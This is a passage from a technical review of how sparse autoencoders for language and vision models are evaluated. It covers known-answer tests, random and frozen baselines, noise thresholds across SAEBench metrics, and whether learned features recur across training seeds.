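Makelov and colleagues first checked that this dictionary worked. Replacing activations with their reconstructions should preserve the model's preference for the right name. Replacing each reconstruction with the average activation, while keeping the error term, should remove that preference. They then used the dictionary as a standard for evaluating SAEs.

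The main test measures control. To change the recipient from Mary to another name, the evaluator uses the activation from a sentence that already has the new name as a target. A search then removes some of the original sentence's active features and adds some of the target's to bring the edited activation close to the target. A good SAE makes this possible with few changes. The search can pick different features for every sentence, so an SAE gets credit for useful features even if nobody can interpret them.

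In the 2024 version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, SAEs controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary. The SAEs sometimes learned only the stronger of two attributes, or split a two-valued attribute into many features. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* points out that this evaluation was exploratory and had not tried to get the best performance from SAEs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) then revised their conclusion, reporting that the newer Gated and TopK SAEs were competitive with the supervised features when trained on sentences from the task.

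Negative results call for caution, because the choice of SAE reversed the conclusion even though the reference dictionary was sound both times. The method also takes considerable work for each task, since researchers must first find out which attributes the model uses. A list of attributes that seems reasonable may give a poor reconstruction.

### SAEs with random parts

The known-answer tests above need special data, models or tasks, but Korznikov and colleagues proposed a check that works on any model. They trained ordinary SAEs and three deliberately weakened versions on the same data with the same settings.

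- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- The *frozen encoder* keeps random encoder directions, so each feature responds to a random direction in the activation. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions that can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

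In the paper's headline comparison, these baselines nearly match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), one-feature probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). However, the full results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, at layer 12 with an L0 of 160, show that the probing and editing figures come from different baselines.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
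|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder is the best of the three at probing but the worst at editing, where the soft-frozen decoder is best. The strictly frozen versions also reconstruct much less accurately than the trained SAE. They do slightly better with JumpReLU, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAE.

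An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is close to no success. Even trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B. The 20 comparisons in those two settings, out of the paper's 30 on editing, reveal little about random features because the test barely works there for any SAE. Trained SAEs were significantly better in eight of the ten comparisons at layer 12, where editing does work, and the two exceptions both involved soft-frozen SAEs.

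In probing, SAEs with a frozen decoder scored within 0.03 of the fully trained version for BatchTopK and within 0.002 for JumpReLU. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the dictionary, since a few of 73,728 features are likely to correlate with any concept by chance. Another possible explanation is that probing depends only on when features fire, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained when the decoder is frozen.

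The same applies to automated interpretability. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on a test where guessing gives 0.5, but its encoder had trained without restriction. The frozen encoder is a stricter control for this test, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. It is not very surprising that some did so well, because texts that produce a large value along any direction, even a random one, have similar activations along that direction and may well share a topic.

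### Whether the soft-frozen decoder is random

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most striking results, and their interpretation depends largely on whether its features count as random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that they almost do. In 2,304 dimensions, a true feature in an arbitrary direction has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the permitted range of any decoder direction, so the SAE cannot represent that feature exactly.

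But it can represent the feature approximately. Let $r$ be the random starting direction, and let $f$ be a true feature at right angles to it, as two random directions nearly are in so many dimensions. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

has length one and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with $r$, so the rule permits it. Its similarity with the true feature is 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can make the match 30 times closer than chance. The random part remains, and other features have to cancel it, which probably explains some of the loss in reconstruction.

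Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which show how much the learned part matters. The second column below gives the largest learned component that each limit allows, $\sqrt{1 - \tau^2}$ for a minimum similarity of $\tau$. The last row is a frozen decoder that, like the soft-frozen ones, started from uniformly random directions. The frozen decoder in the previous table had better reconstruction because its random directions followed the covariance of real activations.

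| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The soft-frozen SAE is better understood as a trained SAE with inaccurate directions than as a random baseline. Fixing its directions completely lowers explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430 and the editing score from 0.681 to 0.562. Both should have changed little if the random part of each direction were responsible for the good scores.

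It is still a useful control because its editing score shows that an SAE can do as well on RAVEL as a fully trained one even when none of its directions is close to a true feature. A high RAVEL score alone therefore doesn't establish that the directions are right. The probing scores hardly change from one limit to another, so they are even less informative about the decoder.

Ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their random starting points for part of their training. After 5% of training, most decoder directions in one JumpReLU SAE had moved little, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs get much of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

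They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines alongside it, use several seeds, and report the gap on each metric separately. The analysis above also suggests matching the baseline to the claim. A frozen encoder is the relevant control for claims about when features fire, and a strictly frozen decoder is the relevant control for claims about their directions.

### Shuffling the features

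Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, used a simpler control that needs no retraining. They took an SAE's code and reassigned each value to another feature, using one random permutation $\pi$ for every input:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_{\pi(i)} .$$

The number of active features and their values stay the same, but the values now multiply the wrong directions. In GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, this substantially increased the difference between the model's loss with the original activation and its loss with the reconstruction. The SAEs' performance therefore depended on more than having the right number of active features with the right range of values.

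The shuffling test is much easier to pass than a comparison with frozen baselines. After shuffling, the sum points in a direction almost unrelated to the activation, so nearly any SAE that reconstructs well should get worse. Even an SAE with a frozen random decoder should, because its encoder has learned when to use each random direction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that an uninterpretable dictionary might be just as sensitive to shuffling. The control is most useful for catching errors in an evaluation, because a score that stays the same after shuffling does not depend on which features are active.

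## Noise, random seeds and the smallest difference that counts

Many comparisons between SAEs depend on score differences of a few hundredths. In the probing test, for example, SAEs with a frozen random decoder scored within 0.03 of fully trained ones. A difference that small may be due to chance. Most tests involve random choices, such as which 1,000 features a language model describes, so the same SAE gets a slightly different score each time. Training is also random, so a second run produces a different SAE.

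Chanin measured both kinds of noise in an audit of six SAEBench tests: sparse probing on SAEBench's own five datasets, the sae-probes version with 113 datasets, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL.

### Evaluating one SAE five times

Chanin first ran every test five times on one public SAE, a JumpReLU model from Gemma Scope with 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed of the evaluation changed between runs, so any spread in the scores is noise.

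If a test's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between two single scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. Two equally good SAEs would then differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$ only 5% of the time. But $\sigma$ is unknown, and five runs give only a rough estimate $s$. The correction for this is to replace 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

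$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s .$$

This is the minimum reliable difference between two SAEs that an evaluator has scored once each.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
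| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The minimum reliable difference for one-feature probing is almost nine times as large on SAEBench's original version as on sae-probes, so a gap of 0.02 would be convincing on sae-probes but not on SAEBench's version. For TPP with 50 features, the minimum reliable difference is nearly as large as the score, and with 10 features it is larger (0.039, against an average score of 0.025).

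RAVEL's disentanglement score varies very little between runs, even though it is the average of two noisy scores, cause and isolation. The errors in those two scores must nearly cancel, so that a run with a higher cause score has a lower isolation score. This is probably because the learned mask transfers slightly more features in some runs than in others. An evaluator can therefore trust a small gap in disentanglement but not a similar gap in cause or isolation alone.

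Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs per SAE it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S} ,$$

which is about $2.27\,s$ for three runs and $1.46\,s$ for five. Chanin's paper gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, but these figures do not follow from its formula and would make small gaps look more reliable than they are.

The thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the five runs on three other public SAEs and describes the noise as varying by up to about a factor of two, but it varies much more for some scores: the standard deviation of TPP with 50 features was 0.003 on a Llama-3.1-8B SAE and 0.025 on a Gemma SAE with 16,000 features, which gives thresholds of 0.012 and 0.098. The table is a good guide to which tests are noisy, but anyone whose conclusion depends on a small gap should measure the noise on their own SAEs. Even then, about one in 20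 comparisons with no real difference will pass the threshold by chance.

### Following the scores through training

For the second part of the audit, Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, one of each type with 50 active features and one with 100, and scored them at 28 points during 1.5 billion tokens of training. If a test measures quality, its score should normally rise as the SAE learns. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score all rose. TPP rose when the evaluator zeroed up to 10 features but fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more were zeroed. SCR also fell when 50 or more were zeroed. Even with the usual 10, it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

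Longer training can make features worse (feature absorption tends to increase, for instance), so a falling score alone does not prove that a test is faulty. Ghosh and colleagues report that on Qwen3-8B, SCR fell from 0.273 for a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens to −0.012 for one trained on 500 million. One-feature probing also fell, from 0.738 to 0.646, so part of the decline in SCR may reflect worse features. In Chanin's experiment, however, the other tests improved while SCR and TPP declined, so a fault in SCR and TPP is the more likely explanation.

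Chanin then asked whether the tests could distinguish similar SAEs. The four variants were all Matryoshka SAEs and differed only in how many nested prefixes, from one to four, each training step used. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds and scored it at nine checkpoints. The variance of each score then splits into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training seeds of the same variant, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. The share that belongs to the variants is

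$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}} .$$

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% less than once in 1,000 trials.

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
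| SCR, 10 features | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 50 features | 5% | 17% | 78% |

Only seven of the 34 scores passed 20%. Three of these measure reconstruction, and one is the share of features that are not dead. The others are sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The remaining 27 may have failed because they are too noisy or because the four variants are about equally good at what they measure, and the audit can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, someone who ran these tests once on similar SAEs could easily pick a winner that ranked first only because of the seed.

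Repeating the evaluation is not enough. In sparse probing, training seeds account for 71% of the variance in the one-feature score, and rerunning the test on the same SAE does not average that out. Researchers need to train several SAEs with each training method before claiming that one method is better. The formula for $S$ runs still applies if $s$ is the standard deviation between training runs.

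Different tests also tended to rank similar SAEs differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the first experiment, but only 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. These correlations are rough because each set had only four SAEs, but the drop suggests that tests are likely to agree only when the SAEs are very different.

### Comparing the scores with known features

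Because a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial activations, using five architectures and seven values of L0. Chanin then checked whether each test ranked the SAEs in the same order as matched cosine similarity, which measures how closely an SAE's directions match the true ones. In the artificial version of sparse probing, the task is to predict whether a given true feature, or a combination such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", is active. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so Chanin could not check them this way.

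Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 on tasks that involved at least one feature the SAE had room for. It agreed less well with firing F1, which measures whether features are active at the right times. A probe can learn its own threshold for each feature, so sparse probing does not penalise a feature that also fires weakly when it should be inactive. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 features, nearly all the SAEs recognised single features with an accuracy above 0.99, even though their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

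The next table gives the rank correlations for SCR and TPP.

| Test | 10 features zeroed | 100 features zeroed | 500 features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, true features the SAE has room for | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, true features it has no room for | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

The last row is a negative control. These SAEs have 4,096 features, but there are 16,384 true features, so Chanin assumed that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent and miss the others. A test of SAE quality should not depend on the missing features, yet TPP agreed with the ground truth better on them than on the features the SAEs could represent.

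SCR looks acceptable with 10 features, but when Chanin tested a perfect SAE, built from the true features and their exact values, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This is possibly because a perfect SAE holds the unwanted concept in one or two features. The evaluator still zeroes ten, and the other eight or nine may be useful to the classifier. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as the number of zeroed features grows. SCR's correlation also changed with the data, from +0.90 when feature strengths varied more to −0.10 when features fired more often, although each figure comes from only five trained SAEs.

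### What happens when the decoder is wrong

Chanin also tested two deliberately broken copies of a Gemma Scope SAE. The first kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the features, much as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal did. The second had random weights and a firing threshold that gave it the same L0 as the original.

| SAE | Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | sae-probes, $k = 5$ | Automated interpretability | RAVEL, disentanglement | SCR, 10 features | TPP, 10 features |
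|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder does not change the results of either probing test or of automated interpretability, because these tests use only the encoder. It would not change matched cosine similarity either, since that measure compares two sets of directions regardless of when each feature fires.

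This complicates Chanin's advice to drop SCR and TPP, which are two of the only three audited tests that use the decoder. Anyone who follows it needs RAVEL or a reconstruction score to check the decoder directions. But TPP is the least convincing of the three. Chanin treats its drop from 0.046 to 0.004 as clear, but the standard deviations across three runs per SAE were 0.029 and 0.008. By the formula above, the drop of 0.042 would have to exceed about 0.048 to count.

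The useful range of probing scores is also narrow, because even the random SAE scores above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A five-feature score of 0.80 is only about halfway between the random SAE's score and a good SAE's.

### How far the audit reaches

The training experiments used one language model, and the comparison with true features used one family of artificial data. The first set of SAEs had only one training seed per type. The Matryoshka variants had three, which is barely enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from differences between variants. For sae-probes, that share was 27% at $k = 1$, 15% at $k = 2$ and 25% at $k = 5$, and the dip at $k = 2$ probably reflects how imprecise these estimates are.

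The audit also left out feature absorption and unlearning. The omission of absorption matters for the ranking of architectures. Shi and colleagues point out that Matryoshka SAEs still do better on absorption and RAVEL when SCR and TPP are set aside, but nobody has audited the absorption score in this way. Researchers also still use the two discredited tests. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months after the audit, reports both with 2 to 100 zeroed features.

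### Reading a published table against the thresholds

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, report small gains that these thresholds can help judge. They randomly replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "..." to break up words that usually occur together and so reduce feature absorption. This is unrelated to masking features at evaluation time. They trained 4,096-feature Matryoshka SAEs with and without the replacement, and describe the improvement as consistent across metrics. The table shows the changes on Gemma-2-2B in percentage points, next to Chanin's thresholds.

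| Test | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | −0.3 | +4.0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 3.5 ($k = 1$) or 1.2 ($k = 5$) |
| TPP | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −1.6 | 3.9 (10 features) or 8.3 (50) |
| SCR | −1.5 | +7.1 | −0.5 | +4.3 | 3.1 (10 features) or 8.6 (500) |

The paper does not state how many features each score uses, so the last column gives two possibilities. The thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from an SAE with a different architecture and 16 times as many features.

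Seven of the 12 changes are negative. None of the TPP changes comes close to the thresholds shown. Two SCR gains pass the lower threshold, but a higher SCR score is weak evidence of a better SAE. The gain of 4.0 points in sparse probing at L0 = 40 passes both thresholds, but there is no similar gain at L0 = 20 or 80. The SAE without token replacement scored 73.3% at L0 = 40, lower than at 20 or 80, while the SAE with replacement scored 77.3%, about three points higher than at 20 or 80. An isolated jump like this could come from the training seed, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

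The results on Pythia-160M are more favourable, with gains of about two points in sparse probing at the two lowest values of L0. Chanin did not measure the noise on any Pythia SAE. If it is similar to the noise on the GPT-2 SAE in the audit, the threshold would be about 2.4 points at $k = 1$ and 1.2 at $k = 5$, so it is unclear whether the gains are reliable. Absorption, which the method was designed to reduce, fell at all four values of L0 on Pythia but only at the lower two on Gemma. The method may well work, but showing that would take several training runs per condition.

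### Which features come back after retraining

Two training runs with the same scores may find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the two SAEs' features one to one by cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

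By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,768 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42%. The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. Among nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some features would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

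Some features without a counterpart are still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE fired on fragments of longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. On average, features that recurred in more SAEs were easier to explain, but any one training run is likely to miss some interpretable features that another would find.

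The share of recurring features fell as the SAEs got wider or had more active features, and rose with longer training. ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also reports that the share fell with width, from 91.8% at 512 features to 54.5% at 32,768, although the widest SAEs had twice as many active features. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations cause some of the failures to recur among the most important features, but such features are a small part of the dictionary.

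Shared starting weights can make features look more reliable than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Features that appear in two of these SAEs may therefore be similar partly because the SAEs had the same starting weights, so the similarity is weak evidence that the model itself has those features.

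Measured consistency also depends on how researchers count matches. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the strict measure and a looser one, the share of features with a similarity above 0.7 to any feature in the other SAE. It also excludes features whose encoder and decoder directions barely align. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the average similarity of the matched pairs, which needs no cutoff. Any of these measures can show that a method is unreliable, but a high value does not show that the method has found the model's true features. For example, PCA gives the same orthogonal directions every time on the same data, but this does not prove that the model's features are orthogonal.

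### Steady scores from different features

SAEBench scores are a poor guide to whether features recur. Among Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B, training on 5 million tokens brought loss recovered within 0.005 of the 500-million-token reference, but only 1.1% of the features met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared feature. With 50 million tokens, the share was 18.2%. The amount of data also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random seeds, but it shows that two SAEs can perform almost equally well with largely different features. This may be partly because stable features account for most of an SAE's performance, as Gerasimov and colleagues found.

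These numbers depend heavily on the cutoff of 0.7. At 50 million tokens, the Qwen SAEs shared 49.5% of their features with the reference at a cutoff of 0.5, and 72.8% at 0.3. But features matched at a lower similarity can have little in common. In a ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a feature for medical words such as "cancer" was matched, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, to a reference feature that fired on mathematical expressions and code.

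### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction and still fire on different inputs, so removing them may change the model in different ways. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li removed a feature at one layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's final output, then separately removed its partner from an SAE with another seed and recorded the change $\delta'$. The error is

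$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} ,$$

summed over 500 images that had played no part in training the SAEs. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. If the second change has the same direction as the first but only half the size, the error is exactly 0.25.

| Model and layer | SAE features | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Pairs with both similarities above 0.7 |
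|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 |

No pair passed when Li used SAEs with random decoder directions or randomly reassigned the partners among trained features, so a lenient test does not explain the successes. All the pairs that passed had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but many pairs above that level failed, including 208 of the 512 at DINOv2's layer 6. Combining several features of the second SAE to imitate one from the first fixed few of the failures, so feature splitting does not explain most of them.

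A formula from the same study shows why 0.7 is too low for this purpose. At the layer where the evaluator removes the features, the error between their two contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two features' values agree across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the best possible $r$, the error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. Two features that fire identically ($\rho = 1$) but have a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51. To get down to 0.25, the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87.

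This error is also a faster substitute for the full test, because it does not require running the rest of the model. It predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At DINOv2's layer 6, it added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. An evaluator could use it to screen all the matches and run the full test only on the features that matter for a conclusion.

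Li used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the type that tends to be most consistent between seeds. Nobody has yet run the same test on TopK SAEs for language models, where a smaller share of features may pass. Fewer features are consistent across many seeds than between two. Of the 640 features that Li sampled in each of the three settings, only 50, 211 and 368 had the same effect as their partners in all four other SAEs.
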